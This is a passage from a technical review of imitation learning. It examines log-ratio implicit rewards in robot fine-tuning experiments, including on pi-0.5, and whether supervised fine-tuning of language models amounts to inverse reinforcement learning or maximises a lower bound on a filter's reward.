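The larger tests use neural networks and simulated robots. Watson and colleagues tested each method on four walking robots with 1, 3, 10 or 30 demonstrations, repeating every run with ten random seeds. The log-ratio method closely matched the best of five other imitation methods on each robot and at each dataset size, but several older methods could already do these tasks well.

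The advantage was clearer on a robot hand with 27 action dimensions, which had to open a door and use a hammer. Methods that train a reward and a policy against each other became unstable on these tasks, while the log-ratio method matched or beat the cloned policy it started from. It also needed less interaction than a reinforcement learning baseline that had both the demonstrations and the true reward, and it often reached the same final performance. The researchers presume that the cloned starting policy and the shaped reward both helped, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

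The next experiments used 25, 50, 100 or 200 human demonstrations of mixed quality for three manipulation tasks: lifting an object, moving a can, and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The method needed up to 200 demonstrations to do the tasks reliably, and DAC struggled with the harder ones. When the policy received camera images instead of object positions, the method solved the first two tasks but not the nut task, where the clone had also failed.

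On some of the control tasks, fine-tuning succeeded with a single demonstration, even though the clone fitted to it performed poorly. On the simulated humanoid, whose state has 376 dimensions, cloning did badly even with all 200 available demonstrations. Some of the fine-tuned policies learned to stand, which earns a return of about 5,000, but walking earns about 9,000. Watson and colleagues believe that regularising the clone more may solve this. The humanoid task would have been a natural place to test the penalty, but they report no such test.

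Results were also weaker when the learner trained on a fixed set of recorded experience instead of acting for itself. No method solved the walking tasks in this setting with few demonstrations. With more, the log-ratio method did reasonably well, partly because its cloned policy was already good. DemoDICE and SMODICE, two methods designed for this setting, were strong with few demonstrations but gained less from additional ones. On the manipulation tasks, recordings of imperfect human behaviour did little to help the log-ratio method improve, especially on the harder tasks.

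### Removing one part at a time

The full method has many parts besides the reward. It starts from the clone, penalises departures from it, uses a stationary policy and refines the reward during training. It also pre-trains the critic, the network that estimates Q, and pushes its estimates to be flat around demonstrated actions. Watson and colleagues tested these parts by removing them or adding them to rival methods.

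The best evidence that the log-ratio reward matters comes from comparisons with IQ-Learn and PPIL. Both methods quickly lost the benefit of a cloned starting policy because their rewards and critics still started out random. Adding a KL penalty towards the clone improved their early performance, as did adding stationary policies on top of that, but neither change made them as stable as the log-ratio method on the robot hand or with fixed data. With both additions, they shared the log-ratio method's cloned starting policy, architecture and KL penalty, so the main remaining difference was where the reward and critic came from.

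Replacing the log-ratio with a constant gave more mixed results. A reward of +1 per step was enough for Hopper, a one-legged robot, but not for Walker. Both tasks end if the robot falls, so any constant positive reward encourages staying upright. A reward of −1 per step, which encourages finishing quickly, was enough for lifting an object but not for the nut task. The log-ratio roughly matched or beat the constant in each case. Good scores on Hopper or the lifting task are therefore weak evidence that the log-ratio captures anything about the demonstrator's preferences.

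Ordinary networks could not complete the comparison because the log-probabilities in the reward varied so much in size that training broke down numerically. Changing only the policy to a stationary one made little difference to IQ-Learn and PPIL on the walking robots, so the architecture probably matters because the reward depends on the clone's probabilities, not because it represents policies better.

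Refinement, which lowers the reward on the learner's own samples, made results more consistent between runs and mattered most when there were few demonstrations. The second finding casts some doubt on the claim that the penalty can stand in for the game. The theorem is a reason to penalise the clone when demonstrations cover too little of the problem, but that is also when the experiments depended most on refinement, which is a version of the game.

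Without cloning, learning the reward through refinement alone failed on every task tested. The paper cautions that the training settings had been chosen with a good starting point in mind, and that refinement lacked the special loss used to fit the clone. The failure shows how much this implementation depends on cloning, but better settings might still let refinement find a good log-ratio reward from scratch.

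The critic components mattered less. Pre-training the critic helped only slightly. Flattening it around demonstrated actions usually made learning faster and steadier, but Ant, a four-legged robot, performed better without flattening. The researchers suggest that flattening encourages copying the demonstrator rather than improving on it.

### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

In the theorem, the penalty on the clone's weights has strength λ = (α − β)/α. In the neural-network experiments, Watson and colleagues stopped training early instead of tuning a penalty. The loss they print for fitting these policies combines a squared error with a log-likelihood and has no KL term.

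Early stopping can have a similar effect to a penalty if training begins at the prior. Suppose the demonstrations visit two states equally often, the policy has a separate adjustable preference in each, and the demonstrator goes left 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. A policy-space penalty with λ = 0.5 gives a clone that goes left 79.0% and 56.7% of the time. If unpenalised gradient training in small steps from the uniform prior is stopped when it reaches 79.0% in the first state, the policy goes left 57.8% of the time in the second, close to the penalised clone's 56.7%.

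But the researchers chose the stopping time to balance the clone's accuracy against its randomness, not to match λ. A clone trained for too long explores too little during reinforcement learning. They used 25,000 training steps for the four walking robots and 500 for the humanoid, at the same learning rate. They also used the same cloning settings for the walking robots whether or not the learner could interact, although β was 0.01 with interaction and 0.1 without. If α was the same in both cases, the theorem would require a different penalty for each.

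Watson and colleagues also departed from the theorem when fine-tuning the cloned policy. They penalised distance from that policy instead of from the theorem's prior, because fine-tuning against a uniform prior diverged. If the learner continues to perform well under this penalty, that may be due to the penalty, the log-ratio reward, or both.

### From simple networks to a large robot model

Watson and Peters noted in 2023 that researchers had demonstrated the method only with simple feedforward policies. In a bachelor's thesis, *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning for Vision-Language-Action models*, Scherer (2025) rebuilt the software and matched the original results on the manipulation tasks, although with a single run per setting. Scherer then applied the method to π0, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

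In this version the clone received π0's embeddings, the 1,024 numbers the model uses to represent a scene internally, rather than the images themselves. With a poorly trained π0, success at fitting a square ring onto a peg rose from about 25% to as much as 60%. With a better-trained π0, the method improved only one of three tasks, moving a can.

Scherer found a likely cause in the clone's uncertainty. With object positions as input, the clone's actions were more random in states the learner reached than in demonstrated states, as the log-ratio reward requires. With embeddings as input, they were equally random in both, so the reward could not distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Adding the object positions to the embeddings restored the difference, but it shrank as the clone received more of the embedding. Retraining the part of π0 that processes images did not help, and the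 thesis does not identify the underlying cause.

### The 2026 results

Scherer and colleagues gave the clone its own image encoder and applied the method to pi-0.5, a newer model of the same kind. They trained pi-0.5 on 200 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, then froze it. During fine-tuning, pi-0.5 plans ten actions at a time, while a much smaller policy, initialised by cloning, chooses an action at every step. The robot carries out the average of the two policies' actions. They trained the small policy using the log-ratio of its cloned version to a uniform prior as the reward.

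They ran each method five times, for about half a million steps per run. The table gives median success rates.

| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5, 2,000 demonstrations | Log-ratio, averaged actions | Log-ratio, residual actions | ResFit | Reward of −1 per step, averaged actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | not tested | 96% | 94% | 96% | 82% |
| Coffee | 78% | 90% | 98% | 78% | 100% | 5% |
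| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 76% | 80% | 66% | 94% | 10% |
| Threading | 14% | 2% | 92% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 54% | 27% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 12% |

The abstract reports a success rate of at least 90% on five of the six tasks, but the median success rate with averaged actions exceeds 90% on only four. One of those four is Hammer Cleanup, where pi-0.5 had little room to improve. The large gain was on Threading, where pi-0.5 usually failed because its movements varied too much around the moment of insertion, and the fine-tuned policy learned to line up before inserting.

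ResFit, the strongest competing method, also trains a small policy to correct a frozen model, but it learns from a signal that arrives only on success. It did better than the log-ratio method on Mug Cleanup and about as well on Square, Coffee and Hammer Cleanup. On Threading, its median was zero and its upper quartile was 96%, so some runs learned the task and others collapsed. Two other published methods, Policy Decorator and the reinforcement learning part of PLD, were less reliable overall. Only the log-ratio method with averaged actions avoided an early drop in performance on all six tasks. On Nut Assembly, a long task, it preserved pi-0.5's low success rate but did not improve it much.

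The last column is the closest to a test of the reward. Its learner had the same type of policy, cloned start and initial data as the log-ratio learner, but received −1 per step until it succeeded. On Hammer Cleanup it ended at 12%, far below the 98% of pi-0.5 alone. But it also had no KL penalty towards the clone, so the reward was not the only difference between the two learners. In the 2023 tests, a constant reward inside the original method was enough for the lifting task, which suggests that the penalty may account for part of the stability. Testing a learner with a reward of −1 per step and the same penalty would settle this.

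Adding demonstrations usually worked less well than interaction. Scherer and colleagues trained pi-0.5 on 2,000 demonstrations instead of 200 for five tasks, and it beat the averaged log-ratio method only on Nut Assembly. On Threading, its success rate fell from 14% to 2%.

The method was also tested on a real robot arm, which had to push a cube along a marked track and over a finish line without letting it slide off the rounded tip of the tool. After 50,000 steps, about 28 minutes of interaction, the robot succeeded almost every time. When pi-0.5 was instead trained on 50,000 additional demonstrated steps, it succeeded about half the time.

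Some of the improvement since 2023 comes from better engineering. Scherer and colleagues changed the critic, normalised the networks differently and enlarged the image encoder. Without pi-0.5, the old and new versions performed similarly at moving a can, but the new one learned the square-nut task from images much more efficiently.

### What the clone has to copy

The small policy can also learn a residual, a correction that the robot adds to pi-0.5's action. Scherer and colleagues used behavioural cloning to fit this residual to the difference between the demonstrated action and pi-0.5's. The resulting reward poorly distinguished demonstrated behaviour from the learner's own. They attribute this to the residual clone modelling pi-0.5's errors instead of the demonstrator's behaviour.

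Suppose the demonstrator moves the arm 5 cm in two very similar states, and pi-0.5 predicts 4.9 cm in one and 5.2 cm in the other. The residual clone has to copy corrections of +0.1 cm and −0.2 cm. If these errors have no clear pattern, it learns a wide distribution around zero, so many corrections receive similar rewards. A clone of the full action can learn to move 5 cm, because that is the target in both states.

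The weaker reward did not always lead to worse results. Residual learning was unstable on Coffee and Mug Cleanup, but on Threading it reached 94% and learned faster than averaging. In Scherer's thesis, residuals worked better than averaging on all three tasks, although the clone's uncertainty was already unreliable in those experiments. Averaging also limits how far the small policy can correct the large frozen one, which still supplies half of each action.

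The reward also reflects faults in the demonstrations. Scherer and colleagues point out that the method will reinforce any hesitation by the demonstrator, and that a weak clone makes learning less efficient.

### How to isolate the penalty

Scherer and colleagues fitted their clones without a weight-space penalty, but they trained them for a fixed number of steps (25,000 when using images), which may have limited overfitting as a penalty would. We don't know whether an explicit penalty would have improved the reward, because neither they nor Watson and colleagues varied it. Li and colleagues varied weight decay but never trained a policy on the clone's log-ratio.

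To isolate the penalty's effect, a researcher could fit the same stationary network to the same demonstrations with several values of λ, including zero, and train each clone until it stops improving. Every learner should then start from the same policy, with the same β and uniform prior and without refinement, so that only the rewards differ. If each learner started from its own clone, a better result might only mean that the penalty had produced a better starting policy. The small problems with known dynamics are the best place to begin, since fine-tuning against a uniform prior diverged in the robot experiments.

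The theorem also suggests how the best λ should change. Take one state, a demonstrator who goes left 90% of the time, α = 1, and a weight-space KL equal to the policy-space KL. For the trained learner to match the demonstrator, as it does under IRL, the penalty has to increase as β falls:

| β | λ that reproduces IRL's reward | λ in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
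| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

If the penalty helps only by preventing overfitting, the best λ should depend mainly on the number of demonstrations and fall as that number grows. If the penalty substitutes for the game, the best λ should rise when β falls, even with plenty of demonstrations. An experiment that varied both β and the number of demonstrations could distinguish these explanations.

An experiment testing the claim would need to measure how closely the learner matches the demonstrator, or compute the IRL score directly. Task return alone could mislead, because a policy that exaggerates the demonstrator's preferences often earns more. In the building with two doors, for example, the learner trained on the unpenalised clone's reward found the prize more often than the demonstrator did, so using no penalty would look best if judged by return.

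## Does fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations also optimise a hidden reward?

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on examples of good responses to prompts. SFT is behavioural cloning applied to text. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and training maximises the log-probability of the tokens the demonstrator wrote.

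Two claims connect SFT to a hidden reward. The implicit-reward claim is that the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probabilities to a reference model's is a reward that explains the demonstrations. The lower-bound claim is that SFT maximises a lower bound on a reward that already exists, such as whether a response passed the filter that selected the training data. Only the first claim would make SFT a form of IRL, because IRL infers a reward from behaviour.

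### Tokens as actions

Choosing a token simply appends it to the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and known. Lucky outcomes, like those in the corridor with a red room and a blue room, therefore cannot distort the reward. If the game starts from the prompts in the dataset, the unrestricted game at equal temperatures reduces to cloning, even with only a few examples.

Covariate shift, which language researchers call exposure bias, remains even when the dynamics are known. If the model has a 1% chance at each token of making a mistake the demonstrator would never make, 63% of its 100-token responses contain at least one such mistake. *Why do we need RLHF*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites evidence that when a small model learns from a large one, including the small model's own output in training improves instruction following compared with SFT. Running the learner is much easier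 in text than on a robot, since it takes only computing time.

The pretrained model is the natural choice for the prior p. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 10% to 30%, its log-ratio reward at α = 1 is log 3 ≈ 1.10. A response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, so if each of 100 tokens becomes 1.05 times as likely, each token's reward is about 0.049 and the total is about 4.88.

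However, ordinary SFT starts at the pretrained model but has no KL penalty, or any other term in the loss, to keep the model close to it. The data processing bound of Watson and colleagues gives no guarantee here either, because an ordinary language model has fixed weights.

### Reading a reward off a language model

Hao Sun's *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) described learning from demonstrations as a choice of which divergence to minimise, with SFT as the choice that favours covering everything the demonstrator does. Later papers extracted a reward from the trained model.

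Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat a model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, as soft Q values, and call the reward these imply for each token the endogenous reward. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave

α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The second term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so this reward ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. For a pretrained model, the reward favours text resembling what was common in its training data. If a misconception appears more often than the correct answer, the misconception can get the higher reward.

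*Generalist Reward Models* acknowledges that the demonstrator's true reward remains unidentified, but bounds the error in the probability that one response is preferred to another. For responses of H tokens, the error is at most αHε/2, where ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1, H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.5, so a preference of 50% could be estimated as anything from 0% to 100%. The bound is therefore too loose to be of much use for responses of ordinary length unless the clone is extremely accurate.

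The paper reports that this reward outperformed methods that prompt a language model to judge responses, and that it could also outperform reward models trained on human preferences. It proves that reinforcement learning on the reward improves the error bound from quadratic to linear in response length. Both bounds are upper limits, however, and Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning's error need not grow quadratically.

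Individual token rewards are less certain than the total, because they also depend on the arbitrary constant in each state's logits. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, assume these constants vary less between states than the true values do. To test this indirectly, they fine-tuned four models on different quarters of a dataset and used each model's logits to rank the steps in solutions to maths problems. The four rankings agreed almost perfectly, and the correlation stayed positive for models with different training. But this agreement doesn't show that the values measure quality, because the four models started from the same pretrained weights and could share arbitrary constants.

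### Training on the extracted reward

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is equivalent to token-level IQ-Learn without discounting or a reward penalty. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then used the implicit reward to improve them with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reward for a token is its log-probability in the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability in a reference checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning.

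The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each new model's responses to those of the SFT model on AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following prompts. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Log-ratio to checkpoint, for each token | Same reward, given only at the end | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% |
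| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

The last column uses the reward that the theory supports most directly, but this reward either barely improved the model or made it worse. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model can raise its total by writing less. For example, ten tokens at 50% each total −6.9, compared with −13.9 for 20 tokens. An entropy bonus at the same temperature would offset this, but the SFT model would then already be optimal.

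Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability removes most of the preference for short responses, but it also changes what the reward measures. Suppose the demonstrator chooses the more common of two tokens 90% of the time, the checkpoint gives that token a probability of 95%, and the finished model gives it the correct 90%. The common token's reward is log(0.90/0.95) = −0.05, while the other token's is log(0.10/0.05) = +0.69. Training on this reward with a KL penalty of strength 1 from the finished model lowers the common token's probability from 90% to 81%. The reward reflects how the model changed during the last half of fine-tuning, which may be useful even where it differs from the demonstrator's preference.

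*Beyond Imitation* illustrates the token rewards with a problem about overtime pay. Changing a multiplier in a correct answer from 1.2 to 2.2 gave the wrong digit a low reward and had little effect on most other tokens' rewards. This is a single example, but the table also shows a benefit from rewarding individual tokens, especially for Mistral.

The paper also includes a theorem that the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy divided by μ, where μ measures how strongly a penalty curves around the best reward. However, the proof that SFT is equivalent to IQ-Learn requires that this penalty be absent, which makes μ zero, so the theorem gives no limit on the reward's error.

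### Where the KL penalty went

Wang and colleagues begin with a problem that does contain a KL penalty, in which the model should match the demonstrator's distribution while staying close to the pretrained model. They rewrite this as a game between a reward and a policy, and substitute the log-ratio reward. The pretrained model then appears only in the term −log p, which training cannot change, so this is another instance of the equal-temperature case.

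They attribute the result to the total variation distance, a measure of mismatch. But the formula they use for it holds only for rewards between −½ and ½, and their derivation omits that limit. With unrestricted rewards, the game reduces to cloning for the reason given earlier. The conclusion therefore holds, but total variation doesn't explain it.

Wang and colleagues suggest compensating for the missing penalty with a lower learning rate. They tested this on models they later trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and uses the same log-ratio as its reward. Reducing the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. For Llama-3-8B, reducing the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised the win rate from 17.3% to 19.4%. But with SimPO, another preference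 method, the lower rate cut Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, from 22.6% to 14.9%. A lower learning rate can also help for reasons unrelated to a KL penalty, such as less overfitting.

A more direct test changes the loss. Using the Pearson χ² divergence gives the objective x − x²/4, where x is the response's log-ratio plus a difference of soft values. The x² term is a squared penalty on the implied reward, like the one behind SQIL. The objective peaks at x = 2, so if the soft values cancel, training stops making a response more likely once it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as under the pretrained model. After DPO, this version scored 23.1% with Mistral and 20.1% with Llama, against 21.5% and 19.4% for ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate. Before DPO, it scored slightly worse than SFT. Penalising the reward may therefore leave a better starting point for later training,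 but the gains are small.

Other researchers learn the reward during training instead of extracting it afterwards. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the usual SFT loss with a penalty that links the values of successive states, and reports more varied responses with high task performance. *rePIRL*, presented in 2026, alternates between updating a policy and updating a reward for individual reasoning steps.

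### A lower bound on the filter's reward

The lower-bound claim begins with a reward that somebody else has chosen. Developers often collect many candidate responses and keep only those that pass a check, for example by reaching the right answer. Let R(y) be 1 if response y passes and 0 if it fails. Let π_ref be the policy that wrote the candidates and π the model in training, and write u = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the ratio of their probabilities. The model's success rate is

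E_π[R] = E_ref[u R]

For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use this to obtain

E_π[R] ≥ E_ref[R (1 + log u)] = c E_D⁺[log π(y)] + constant

D⁺ contains the responses that passed, and c is the fraction of candidates that did. The first term on the right is the SFT objective multiplied by c, and the constant depends only on the reference. SFT on the filtered responses therefore maximises a lower bound on the success rate.

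Qin and Springenberg keep the bound's constant in their appendix but leave it out of the main inequality between the success rate and the SFT objective. Without the constant, the inequality is uninformative for text because it always holds, since a success rate is at least zero and a log-probability is at most zero.

The reward in this result comes entirely from the filter. If the developers keep every candidate, every response counts as a success and the bound becomes 1 − KL(π_ref‖π). Maximising this bound still trains the model to copy the demonstrator, but every response has the same reward, so there is no reward to optimise. The reference, π_ref, is whoever wrote the candidates, which may be a person or another model. This role differs from that of the prior in a log-ratio reward.

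### How loose the bound is

The gap for a single successful response is u − 1 − log u.

| Probability under the new model | u | 1 + log u | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Twice as high | 2 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| Ten times as high | 10 | 3.30 | 6.7 |
| 100 tokens, each 5% likelier | 131.5 | 5.88 | 126 |
| A hundred times lower | 0.01 | −3.61 | 3.6 |

Small changes to each token's probability multiply, so the gap for a long response can be very large. The gap in the success rate is smaller because the bound weights each response by how often the reference model produces it. Responses that become 131.5 times likelier can make up at most 0.76% of the reference model's output, since otherwise the new model's probabilities would sum to more than 1. If only those responses pass and the new model always produces one of them, its true success rate is 100% and the bound is 4.5%.

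The looseness of the bound does no harm in that example because passing depends only on the text. A perfect clone of the passing responses always passes, so maximising the bound also maximises the success rate. The bound can mislead when success involves luck. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers, where the left one succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. The reference policy pulls each equally often, so two-thirds of the recorded successes come from the right lever, and SFT learns to pull it two-thirds of the time.

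Putting other policies into the same formula shows why SFT stops there.

| Policy pulls right | True success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 66.7% (SFT) | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 100% | 1.000 | −∞ |

The bound is at its worst for the best policy, because that policy never pulls left, and left pulls sometimes succeeded. SFT still improves on the reference, here and in general. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) points out that the bound is exact at the reference, so any policy that raises the bound above its value there must also raise the true return. Watson and colleagues' bound gives no similar guarantee about the IRL score.

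### Tightening the bound

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each successful example by q(y)/π_ref(y), where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training. In the lever example, if q is the current model and the new model is fitted fully each round, the odds of pulling right double every round, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1 and so on. The policy approaches the best one, although it never sees a recorded failure.

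This depends on knowing the reference. Suppose the reference pulled left 80% of the time, but the researcher assumes it pulled each lever equally often. The recorded successes contain two left pulls for every right one, and each round doubles the odds of pulling left. The policy ends up always pulling left, the worse lever, which succeeds 50% of the time. With the correct reference, the same data lead it to the better lever.

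Qin and Springenberg faced this problem with language models. Their 1,000 reasoning examples came from another company's model, whose probabilities they could not compute, so they used their own starting model as the reference and limited the size of the weights. Compared with SFT on the same data, the weighted method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 56.7% to 66.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and barely changed on MATH 500. The results suggest that weighting can help, but because the reference was a substitute, they don't show that a tighter bound was the reason. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports better final performance from a method that limits each update than from the weighted method.

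### Reward rectification

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, reach a reward from the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. For a demonstrated response y*, the SFT gradient equals

∇ log π(y*) = E_π[(1[y = y*]/π(y)) ∇ log π(y)]

The term 1[y = y*] is a reward of 1 for writing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. Dividing by π(y) compensates for how rarely the model would write it. For example, a model that gives the demonstration a probability of 1% would produce it about once in 100 attempts, and the reward for each success would be multiplied by 100.

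Wu and colleagues argue that this weight makes training unstable and harms generalisation. *GFT* (2026) similarly describes SFT as reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward and high variance. But the variance arises only from estimating the gradient with samples from the model, whereas SFT computes it directly from the demonstration. Wu and colleagues call the reinforcement learning view only "a theoretical lens".

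The proposed correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the gradient by π(y*), which cancels the 1/π(y*) weight. Since π ∇ log π = ∇π, training then maximises the probability of the demonstration instead of its logarithm. That probability is the expected reward under exact match, so DFT optimises the expected reward itself instead of a lower bound on it. In practice, DFT applies the correction to each token separately.

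SFT pushes up a demonstrated token's logit with a gradient of 1 − π, where π is the model's probability for that token. This gradient is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.5 for one at 50%. Under DFT these become 0.0099 and 0.25, so training largely ignores tokens to which the model gives low probability. DFT also doesn't preserve the demonstrator's variation. If a demonstrator goes left 90% of the time, SFT learns to go left 90% of the time, while DFT maximises 0.9x + 0.1(1−x), where x is the probability of going left, and this is highest when the model always goes left.

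Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, while dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) raised it to 31.6%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the averages were 1.0% before training, 6.3% after SFT and 11.0% after DFT. Some of DFT's gain may come from sharpening alone, meaning that the model puts more probability on its most likely answer. The tests sampled answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so sharpening improves accuracy whenever the most likely answer is right.

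### Anchoring the model

Concentrating on likely tokens can also move a model far from its starting point. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT drifted in this way on medical questions. Training favours examples the model already finds likely, which makes them likelier still, and the remaining examples have less and less influence. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty to the DFT loss:

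L_ASFT = L_DFT + λ E[KL(π_base‖π)]

Here π_base is usually the pretrained model, and λ is 0.05. This is a policy-space KL, but in the opposite direction from the penalty in the regularised IRL game. It becomes large when the new model assigns low probability to tokens that were plausible under the pretrained model, which is the kind of narrowing that DFT encourages.

The table gives average accuracy on three medical tests for LLaMA-2-7B and five mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 or 100,000 training examples.

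| Method | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4% | 31.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 33.4% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

The anchor helped most on medical questions with little data, where DFT alone had made the model worse. With 30,000 mathematics examples, DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT, at 27.7% against 27.2%.

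The third row roughly tests whether a KL penalty improves cloning. Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT lowered medical accuracy and made almost no difference in mathematics at these two sizes, so its benefit in ASFT seems to come from restraining DFT's reweighting. The experiment measured only test accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the penalty improved any reward one might infer from the model.

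Zhu and colleagues explain the results by the lower bound, stating that DFT's bound is strictly tighter than SFT's whenever the model gives the demonstrations unequal probabilities. This can't be true everywhere if the bounds include their constants, because SFT's bound is exact when the model equals the reference. The KL penalty also doesn't tighten the bound, since subtracting it leaves a valid but lower one. The case for the penalty is that it limits drift.

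### Whether the model pursues the reward

Any model that gives every token a positive probability is soft-optimal for its own log-ratio reward, so an implicit reward is not evidence that a model has a goal. A model that picks tokens uniformly at random has a reward of zero relative to a uniform prior, and one that habitually misspells "receive" has a reward for the misspelling. The log-ratio formula also applies to a table of word frequencies, because it does not require the model to represent the reward or compare the consequences of different responses.

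Wang and colleagues suggest that implicit rewards may raise questions about environmental awareness and even consciousness in language models, but their derivation doesn't support this because it would also work for any of these simpler models.

A recovered reward can still predict behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied IRL to language models already trained with human feedback to be less toxic. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. Training had optimised those models for an explicit reward, so the result shows that IRL can recover something useful about a known training target. It doesn't show that a model trained only on demonstrations has a target, or that either kind of model represents one internally.

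The lower-bound claim is about how training changes a success rate. The developer applies the filter before training, and the model may never get any information about the check. The clone in the lever example has learned how often each action appears among the successes. This raises its success rate, but it still pulls left a third of the time even though right always succeeds.

Neither claim rules out the model having goals. Demonstrations written by people pursuing goals contain plans, corrections and responses to obstacles, and a model might predict them best by learning some of the same reasoning. To distinguish this from habit, a researcher would have to change what an action does, as with the swapped doors. Suppose the demonstrations show an assistant finding files with one search tool and never with another. The researcher then swaps what the tools do and says so in the prompt. A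 model that has learned only a preference for the first tool's name will keep using that tool, while one that selects actions for their results should switch. The researcher couldn't distinguish these two models using only the original demonstrations or any log-ratio computed on them.
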